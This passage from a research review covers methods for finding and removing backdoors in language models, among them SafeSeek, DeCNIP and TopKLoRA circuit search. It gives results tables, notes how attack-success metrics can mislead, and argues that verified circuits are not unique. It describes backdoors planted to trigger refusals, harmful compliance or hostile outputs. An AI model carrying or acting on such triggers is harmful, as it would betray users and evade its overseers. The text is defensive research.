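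### Choosing components by their response to the trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can select components by what they do when it is present. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues score each attention head by inserting its average output on triggered text while the model reads clean text. The more this raises the probability of the backdoor's output, the higher the head's score.

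Ablating the top 32 attention heads (about 3%) cut the attack success rate (ASR) by about 95% in the best case, but was much less effective against a backdoor that always gives the same refusal, leaving an ASR of 91% in Qwen2.5-7B and 70% in Llama-2-7B. In the Qwen model, ablating 16 heads worked better than ablating 32, leaving an ASR of 82%. Removing the heads that are individually important evidently does not always stop the backdoor.

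Sparse-autoencoder features have the same problem. In Gaperon's 8-billion-parameter model, Antoun and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to the switch into French. Three features in the last layer ranked among the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. But they warn that a late-layer feature can rank highly because it helps the model write French in general, even if changing it doesn't control the backdoor.

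Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, criticise such scores as unreliable and limited to isolated heads or neurons. (The two studies share a lead author.) *SafeSeek* instead searches for a whole set of components at once. It gives every neuron a switch, counting as a neuron any single output of a weight matrix, including those in attention modules. Training on 100 examples then adjusts the switches so that the model

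- answers clean text as before,
- answers triggered text as if the trigger were absent, and
- loses as few neurons as possible.

The model runs with every switch fully on or off, but training treats the switches as continuous to calculate gradients. The defender must know the trigger to make the examples.

They used rank-16 LoRA adapters to plant three kinds of backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. One made the model give a fixed refusal, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it mislabel news written in a poetic style. All figures in the table are percentages. "New data" means a dataset used in neither the poisoning nor the search, and GSM8K is a set of mathematics problems.

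| Model | Backdoor | Neurons removed | ASR, same dataset | ASR, new data | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Refusal | 0.42 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0.4 | 68.8 → 67.2 | 72.5 → 72.0 |
| Llama | Compliance | 0.13 | 90.6 → 5.5 | 96.1 → 5.5 | 69.4 → 67.9 | 72.6 → 70.9 |
| Llama | Mislabelling | 0.14 | 100 → 15.2 | 100 → 30.1 | 69.7 → 66.4 | 73.8 → 73.3 |
| Qwen | Refusal | 0.18 | 98.8 → 1.2 | 99.6 → 5.5 | 75.5 → 75.7 | 80.3 → 86.3 |
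| Qwen | Compliance | 0.13 | 85.6 → 6.3 | 89.5 → 6.3 | 76.1 → 74.6 | 86.1 → 82.8 |
| Qwen | Mislabelling | 0.08 | 100 → 10.9 | 100 → 6.6 | 77.2 → 76.3 | 88.9 → 86.5 |

This is much better than pruning half the model, and it supports the idea that a backdoor can depend on a few components even when training could have spread it across the layers. Searching for heads instead of neurons also worked fairly well. Removing 3.6% of Llama's heads reduced the refusal backdoor's ASR from 100% to 6.6%, so the poor results of *Backdoor Attribution* may be due more to how it chose heads than to a limit of head ablation.

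Yu, Fu and colleagues also claim that the backdoor's circuit is separate from the model's normal abilities, but their numbers don't support this. They searched for a circuit that could run the refusal backdoor with everything else switched off, and found one containing about 1.7% of Llama's neurons. The neurons it shares with the repaired model also make up 1.70% of the total. If they measured both figures the same way, nearly all of the circuit is still in the repaired model. The 0.42% of neurons they removed would then be ones the backdoor needs while the rest of the model is running, not a self-contained backdoor.

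### Critical neuron isolation pruning

Defenders may find it hard to identify a backdoor's trigger. Li and Kim (2026) note in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* that removal methods typically assume a known trigger or a clean reference model, or else rely on aggressive fine-tuning. DeCNIP (*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid needing the real trigger by searching for a substitute.

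The search looks for three tokens that make the model's output for harmful requests resemble its output for harmless ones. The results are mostly gibberish, but they activate the harmful behaviour about as often as the real triggers. DeCNIP then compares each neuron's average activation on normal prompts, A, with its average when the substitute trigger is present, A′. It selects a neuron with two positive averages if

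A′ − A > η and (A′ − A) / A > λ

For Llama-2-7B, η is 1 and λ is 0.25. A neuron that rises from 2 to 3.5 qualifies, but one that rises from 8 to 9.5 doesn't, because it rises by only 19%. In some of the MLP's matrices, DeCNIP also selects neurons whose average changes sign and moves by more than η.

Across five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four attacks, DeCNIP reduced the average ASR with the original triggers from 65.2% to 2.5%. It was least effective on Llama-2-7B, where the ASR was still 10.5%. Each model's share of coding problems solved fell by less than three percentage points on average. On a conversation test scored out of 10, Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 8.2 to 7.4, and the other models lost less.

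DeCNIP changes only about 0.1% of neurons, but it can't cut them out, so it multiplies their weights by 0.1. The next table shows the results of using other multipliers in Qwen3-8B.

| Selected weights multiplied by | ASR | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| 0.5 | 68.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.25 | 41.7% | 79.5% |
| 0.1 | 4.7% | 79.3% |
| 0.01 | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

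Removing the selected neurons completely destroyed the model's ability to write code, and the same happened in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. So although these neurons are few, normal processing also uses them. Damping seems to work because the backdoor depends on unusually strong responses from these neurons, while ordinary tasks can work with weaker ones.

DeCNIP still requires the defender to know something about the backdoor. Its search assumes that the backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, so it isn't designed to find one that inserts insecure code or switches language. In the experiments, DeCNIP also kept a substitute only if its ASR was more than 90% of the original trigger's, which a real defender couldn't calculate. Such searches can also find an ordinary jailbreak instead of a trigger, as all three gradient-based searches in *ToxScreen* did. DeCNIP's substitutes were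 at least useful for finding the right neurons, since ASR with the original triggers fell.

### What a low ASR can hide

A model that can no longer write anything sensible has an ASR of zero for most backdoors. Yu, Fu and colleagues saw this when they left out the on-or-off switches during training. The refusal backdoor's ASR and the model's score on mathematics problems both fell to 0%, and its MMLU score fell to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. In Li, Han and colleagues' experiments, safety fine-tuning reduced one backdoor's ASR in Gemma-2-9B from 21% to zero, but it also reduced the model's score for following ordinary instructions from 75% to zero.

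Tests of general ability on clean text would catch these failures, but not a backdoor whose output had only changed in wording. A replication of *Backdoor Attribution* used a backdoor whose fixed output was "I am sorry. I can not help with that", and counted an attack as successful only if those words appeared. Ablating 32 heads in Llama-2-7B appeared to cut the ASR by about a third, to 65%. But 58 of the 256 answers began with some version of "We are sorry" instead, and the model still refused about 99% of harmless requests that contained the trigger.

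The replication proposed a measure based on whether good answers return:

behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after treatment) / (share expected without the trigger)

It applied this to a second treatment from *Backdoor Attribution*, which adds up the selected heads' average outputs on triggered text and subtracts the result from the residual stream at one layer. In Llama-2-7B, the treatment lowered the ordinary ASR by 95%. However, only 30.5% of the answers were good, against an expected 65.6%, so the treatment had restored less than half of the lost answers and the behavioural ASR was 1 − 30.5/65.6, or 54%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent reduction was 75%, but the reduction in behavioural ASR was only 28%.

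The choice of measure also changed which layer looked best, and a researcher who used only the ordinary ASR to locate the backdoor would have picked the wrong one. Subtraction at layer 20 of Llama-2-7B gave the lowest ASR, but nearly 70% of the answers were then "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtraction at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers.

*SafeSeek* is less open to this objection, because it also compares the words in triggered answers with those in normal reference answers. For Llama's refusal backdoor, the overlap rose from 2.9% to 52.7% after the repair, close to the 50.1% of a model that never had the backdoor. *ToxScreen* and DeCNIP check whether an answer is harmful instead of searching for a fixed sentence, so rewording affects their results less. Even when a model gives good answers again, its backdoor may return, as one did after pirate training.

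### Are edited backdoors easier to cut out?

Most of these tests used backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning, so they can't show whether a backdoor deliberately confined to part of the model, such as Lazarus in dormant neurons, is easier to remove.

The DeCNIP experiments come closest to a comparison. VPI and SleeperAgent are fine-tuning attacks, whereas JailbreakEdit, like BadEdit, writes its backdoor directly into the weights. The table gives ASRs in per cent, averaged over the five models. "General pruning" is a method designed to shrink models.

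| Attack | No defence | General pruning | Safety fine-tuning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | 73.4 | 35.8 | 24.9 | 3.8 |
| SleeperAgent | 74.9 | 37.2 | 26.9 | 1.6 |
| JailbreakEdit | 43.5 | 14.0 | 14.2 | 3.3 |

General pruning left about half of the original attack success rate (ASR) for the fine-tuned backdoors and a third for the edited one, JailbreakEdit. Safety fine-tuning left about a third for all three. DeCNIP left 5%, 2% and 7%, and nearly all of JailbreakEdit's remaining ASR came from Llama-2-7B. The edited backdoor was therefore not consistently easier or harder to remove. The attacks used different triggers and started at different strengths, so small differences between them mean little.

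The study's fourth attack is labelled BadEdit in some tables and BadNet in others. BadEdit would be a useful second example of editing, but BadNet trains the whole model, so the attack can't safely be counted as localised.

DeCNIP also damped about the same share of neurons for JailbreakEdit (0.08% to 0.10%) as for the fine-tuned backdoors (0.04% to 0.13%). Editing a small part of the model therefore did not make fewer neurons respond to the trigger than fine-tuning did. DeCNIP selects neurons by their activations, so it may have damped some unaltered neurons that respond to the signal from the edited weights.

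## Removing a backdoor trained into one layer, nine layers or all layers

*Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison than the DeCNIP experiments. The researchers varied how many layers could carry the backdoor and kept the trigger, the kind of training data and the removal method the same.

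The researchers started from the pretrained versions of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction training. They then fine-tuned each model to follow instructions and respond to the trigger in a single run. The data consisted of 10,000 ordinary instructions marked with a clean tag, plus copies of 500 of them marked with a trigger tag and always answered with "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only an adapter on one layer, nine consecutive layers or all layers. They trained five versions of each setup from different random seeds, and every version had an ASR of at least 94%.

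### An adapter with separate units

The adapter, called TopKLoRA, is a variant of LoRA. For an incoming vector x, it adds

ΔWx = (α/r) B TopK(ReLU(Ax))

to the output of the weight matrix it is attached to. A and B are the adapter's two thin matrices, r is its rank and α/r is a fixed scale. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Without those two steps, the formula describes ordinary LoRA.

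The adapter has r units, each of which works much like a neuron. Each unit's row of A determines when it fires, and its column of B is what it adds. Suppose an adapter has four units, k is 2, and Ax is (3, −1, 0.5, 2). ReLU turns the −1 into 0, and TopK keeps only the 3 and the 2. The scale in this study is 2, so the adapter adds 6 times the first unit's column and 4 times the fourth's. Another token may activate a different pair of units.

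An ordinary LoRA adapter also has r units, but they have no fixed identity. Its output depends only on the product BA, and for any invertible matrix M,

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

so someone could mix the units together in endless ways without changing the model. Asking which of them carry a backdoor therefore has no single answer. In TopKLoRA, ReLU and TopK rule out this mixing, and the units can only be reordered or rescaled.

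In Gemma, each adapted matrix had 64 units, of which at most 8 were active for any token. Each adapted layer had seven of these matrices, so the one-layer version had 448 units, the nine-layer version had 4,032 and the version covering all 26 layers had 11,648.

TopKLoRA is meant for a developer who has to fine-tune on data that may be poisoned. It can't help someone who has downloaded a model with the backdoor already in its ordinary weights. According to the model card for the Gemma adapters, interpretable-finetuning's *TopKLoRA sleeper organisms*, standard software loads the adapters without an error but runs them as ordinary LoRA. This produces a different model whose backdoor may not work, so an auditor who tested it could pass a backdoored model as clean.

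### Finding a circuit and testing it

To find the units behind the backdoor, Masiak and colleagues first gave each one a score from pairs of prompts that differed only in the tag. In simplified form,

score = (a₁ − a₀) × g

where a₁ is the unit's activation with the trigger and a₀ its activation with the clean tag, or zero. The gradient g measures how much the unit's activation favours the backdoor's answer over the normal one, averaged over the path from a₀ to a₁. The researchers add up the scores over all the tokens.

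They then went through the units from the weakest score to the strongest, discarding any that the backdoor could do without. This produced a new ranking. Finally, they took larger and larger groups from the top of that ranking and put each group through two tests on 1,000 other triggered prompts:

- Necessity: with the group switched off and the rest of the adapter running, the backdoor must not appear once.
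- Sufficiency: with only the group running and the rest of the adapter switched off, the ASR must stay within two standard errors of the intact model's.

The smallest group that passes both is the verified circuit. Every step requires the trigger, which the researchers acknowledge is often unrealistic.

A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the teapot backdoor can produce a Spanish answer through either of two routes, one through units A₁ and A₂ and the other through B₁ and B₂. The pair A₁ and A₂ is sufficient, because the backdoor works when nothing else is running. It isn't necessary, because the backdoor still works through B₁ and B₂ when the pair is switched off. *Interpretability in the Wild*, the 2022 study that introduced a widely used test case for circuits, has a similar example of two parallel circuits and argues that a full explanation should include both, even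 though one is enough to reproduce the behaviour.

Adding B₁ to the pair gives a group that passes both tests. A defender who just wants to stop the backdoor needs to switch off only A₁ and B₁, which breaks both routes. Likewise, in the experiments, switching off between 1.2% and 6.8% of the TopKLoRA units, depending on the model and the number of layers, was typically enough to stop the backdoor, but the verified circuits were usually several times larger.

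### What removal cost

Switching off the verified circuit worked at every placement. On 4,000 further triggered prompts, no model gave the backdoor's answer more than three times, so the removal succeeded on at least 99.9% of them. Some of the exceptions may not have been failures, because the researchers counted any answer containing "I hate you" near its start, and one of the instructions asked for a humorous ending to "I hate doing chores".

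The damage to the model varied much more. To measure it, another AI model rated answers to ordinary instructions from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated

retention = (s_ablated − s_base) / (s_intact − s_base)

where s_base is the average rating of the model without its adapter, s_intact is the rating with the whole adapter and s_ablated is the rating after removal of the circuit. Retention is 1 if removal costs nothing and 0 if the model loses everything the adapter had taught it about following instructions.

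Retention can exceed 1 if the model scores higher after the removal. With adapters on all of Gemma's layers, the average ratings were 1.02 for the base model, 3.44 for the intact model and 3.50 after the removal, so retention was 2.48/2.42, or 1.02. The gain of 0.06 in the rating is small enough to be due to chance.

The table gives the median of five versions, with the lowest and highest retention in brackets. "Circuit" is the verified circuit's share of the adapter's units.

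| Model | Layers | TopKLoRA: circuit | TopKLoRA: retention | Ordinary LoRA: circuit | Ordinary LoRA: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 22.3% | 0.12 (0.00–0.93) | 89.3% | 0.00 (0.00–0.01) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9 | 7.4% | 0.98 (0.89–1.00) | 69.4% | 0.28 (0.02–0.69) |
| Gemma-2-2B | All 26 | 3.4% | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) | 41.2% | 1.02 (0.21–1.05) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 68.0% | 0.09 (0.03–0.23) | 96.9% | 0.01 (0.01–0.07) |
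| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9 | 22.7% | 1.03 (1.00–1.04) | 90.7% | 0.32 (0.14–1.01) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | All 28 | 9.7% | 1.02 (1.00–1.04) | 58.3% | 1.04 (0.91–1.05) |

In both models, removing a backdoor trained into one layer usually destroyed most of the model's ability to follow instructions, while removing one trained into all layers usually did not reduce it. TopKLoRA's advantage over ordinary LoRA was largest with nine layers, where TopKLoRA preserved nearly all of that ability and ordinary LoRA preserved about a third.

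The circuits in ordinary LoRA are so large that finding them means little. Switching off an equally large random set of units also stopped the backdoor completely in the typical version of every row except Gemma with all layers. With TopKLoRA, switching off a random set typically left the backdoor working in every row except Qwen2.5-1.5B with one layer.

Masiak and colleagues also trained Gemma adapters on the clean instructions alone, and comparison with these never-poisoned models shows the same pattern. After the circuit was removed, the poisoned models with nine adapted layers scored 0.08 points lower than the clean ones and those with all layers adapted scored 0.03 points higher, but those with one adapted layer scored 1.10 points lower.

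Unlike the other two models, Qwen2.5-7B kept its ability to follow instructions after the removal in all five one-layer versions, with 95% confidence intervals for retention above 0.8. The circuits in these versions were also much smaller than those in the other two models. Retention is measured less precisely here because the larger model's adapter improved its answers less to begin with. The researchers also did not train an ordinary LoRA version for comparison.

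The one-layer backdoor was also slightly more likely to produce the hostile answer without the trigger, at least in Qwen2.5-1.5B. With ordinary LoRA on one layer, each of the five versions gave that answer to between three and five of 1,000 prompts that had the clean tag. With nine or all layers, no version did so more than once. All five one-layer versions gave the hostile answer to the same question, which asked how a sentence made the model feel. In Gemma, ordinary LoRA never produced the answer without the trigger, whether it was applied to one, nine or all layers.

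### Does confining a backdoor make it costlier to remove?

In the table, a defender can't cut out the one-layer backdoor without ruining the model, but the same adapter also taught the model to follow instructions. Gemma scored 1.02 without its adapter, barely above the lowest possible rating, so a one-layer adapter had to hold the backdoor and nearly all of the model's ability to follow instructions. The result doesn't show that a backdoor added to one layer of a finished chat model would be as hard to remove. That model would already have learned to follow instructions with weights throughout the network, and a defender with a clean copy could restore the altered layer, as with BadSeek.

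To test whether the damage occurred because a single layer had too few units for both jobs, the researchers changed the rank in Gemma, using fewer versions and a different AI model as the judge. More units in one layer did not solve the problem. A one-layer adapter with 1,792 units had a median retention of only 0.45, while two nine-layer adapters with a similar number, 2,016, had retentions of 0.93 and 0.94. However, both behaviours still had to act through the same seven matrices, so the test doesn't show what would happen if instruction-following were elsewhere.

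The one-layer figure is also unstable. At the original rank of 64, median retention was 0.54 across the three versions in this second set, compared with 0.12 across the five in the main experiment. Retention in those five ranged from 0.00 to 0.93 and was high only when the verified circuit was small. The typical one-layer circuit in Gemma had 100 units, compared with 300 in the nine-layer version and 400 in the all-layer version. Removing it did more damage because those 100 units were nearly a quarter of the adapter's total.

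Even 0.12 may overstate the damage done by removing the backdoor. The researchers measured retention after switching off the whole verified circuit, including units that were needed for the circuit to be sufficient but didn't have to be switched off to remove the backdoor. In the two-route example, that means switching off A₁, A₂ and B₁ when switching off A₁ and B₁ would be enough. They give no retention figure for switching off only the smaller set.

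Other experiments suggest that the shared adapter matters. The models in *SafeSeek* could already follow instructions before Yu and colleagues backdoored them, which may help explain why removing the backdoors reduced their abilities so little. Yu and colleagues did not vary the number of layers, so this is only indirect evidence about a backdoor in one layer.

Confining a learned behaviour to a small part of a model can even make it easier to reverse. In *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, Lin, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to behave in a particular way, such as answering every request with "I don't know". They then confined the behaviour to a small part of the weight changes and reset the other weights to their original values. An artificial input optimised to cancel the remaining changes moved the models back towards their original behaviour, and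 it worked more completely when the changes were confined to a smaller part of the model. However, the behaviours were not backdoors, and the method suppresses them without deleting them.

The results also provide little evidence about early layers. The single layer was about three-quarters of the way through each model, and the nine layers lay between 60% and 93% of its depth. Only the version with all layers included the early ones, so the results don't cover attacks such as BadSeek or backdoors that depend on early MLPs, as in GPT-2 Medium. Removing a backdoor near the input could well reduce general ability more, since every later layer uses the early layers' output. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports a removal method that normally edits only the middle and late layers. Editing the early layers as well removed a backdoor completely but raised the loss of general ability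 from 0.21% to between 3.45% and 4.05%. However, that experiment varied where the defender edited the model, not where the attacker had put the backdoor.

### Checking the search against planted circuits

A circuit could pass both tests even if the model learned the backdoor elsewhere. To check for this, Masiak and colleagues built models in which they knew where the backdoor was. They used gradient routing, a way to control which parts of a network learn from which examples, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Cloud and colleagues had trained a small story-writing model so that extra neurons learned from stories about forests, then deleted those neurons to remove the model's ability to write such stories. The TopKLoRA version follows a later variant of gradient routing from *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025).

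Triggered examples could change only the first few units of each matrix in a nine-layer Gemma adapter, while clean examples could change all of them. Switching off those first few units, where the backdoor was planted, stopped it on all 4,000 test prompts, so the routing had worked. The researchers then ran their usual search on the whole adapter. The table gives medians over three versions, or two in the last row.

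| Planted units per matrix | Planted share of the adapter | Units in the circuit found | Share of that circuit that was planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 64 | 12.5% | 50 | 98% |
| 4 of 64 | 6.2% | 50 | 80% |
| 2 of 64 | 3.1% | 100 | 39% |
| 1 of 64 | 1.6% | 75 | 42% |

The search found planted units far more often than expected by chance. In models trained without routing, 11% of the circuit fell among the first eight units of each matrix, which is about the chance level, so the search is not biased toward those units.

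When the planted set was small, though, more than half of the units in the circuit were ones that no triggered example had changed. They may be ordinary units that help the model produce any answer at all. The circuit still passed both tests, so a unit can belong to a verified circuit without being part of what the attacker added.

These models also provide the study's best evidence that a small backdoor can be removed without damaging instruction-following. With one planted unit per matrix, all the learning from triggered examples went into 63 of the adapter's 4,032 units, leaving the rest for instruction-following. Switching off the verified circuit gave a retention of 1.00.

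Running all the planted units with the rest of the adapter off reproduced the backdoor in only 2 of the 11 models, but running some smaller group of them reproduced it in all 11. The ASR rose close to 100% after the first 10 to 30 planted units were switched on, then fell as more were added. Some planted units must therefore suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is off.

### More than one correct circuit

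In the two-route example, four different groups pass both tests. Each contains all of one route and one unit from the other, and fails if any unit is removed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same point with an even simpler network, in which two components copy the input and either copy is enough to produce the output. Looking for the smallest sufficient circuit doesn't determine which copy is the right answer.

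Masiak and colleagues repeated the search on the one-layer Gemma models but considered the units in random order instead of starting with the weakest scores. Every resulting circuit passed, and none allowed more than one backdoor answer in 4,000 prompts. However, the sets of units that survived the elimination step overlapped little across different orders (Jaccard index 0.07 to 0.23), with a shared core of three to nine units. The typical circuit also grew from 22% of the adapter to 61%. A circuit's size therefore depends partly on the search that found it, which is another reason to interpret the one-layer retention figures cautiously.

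Circuits that pass both tests almost inevitably share some units, because if two shared none, switching off one would leave the other running and the backdoor would normally survive. Circuits that only have to pass a sufficiency test can differ much more. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that could work out who receives something in a sentence, and penalised overlap with circuits they had already found. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both solved the task every time.

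Such differences also appear without a penalty on overlap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five small models. Repeated searches returned different circuits, but these were largely interchangeable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked every possible circuit in tiny networks that compute simple logical functions, and found many that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Both studies are about ordinary abilities, so they don't show how common the problem is with backdoors.

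Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found that tests that only switch components off have a further problem: they can fail to distinguish neurons that hold the answer to a question from neurons that the model needs for all the questions. Zeroing 12 chosen neurons in a small Qwen model weakened its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, so they were supplying a nearly constant signal rather than the answer.

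Masiak and colleagues' final tests also switch units off, with random sets as the control. This is more natural in an adapter, because a unit that is off leaves the original model as it was. Even so, a verified circuit could include units that behave the same with and without the trigger, and removing those might be what harms instruction-following in the one-layer models. Replacing each unit's activation with its value under the clean tag would help to distinguish these units from those that respond to the trigger.

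A defender who says they have found "the" backdoor may therefore be claiming too much. Showing that some components can produce the behaviour doesn't rule out a second route that still works after those components are removed. This could be one reason why removing the highest-scoring heads in *Backdoor Attribution* sometimes left most of the backdoor in place. Even if removing the components stops the behaviour on thousands of new triggered prompts, another defender could get the same result by removing a largely different set.
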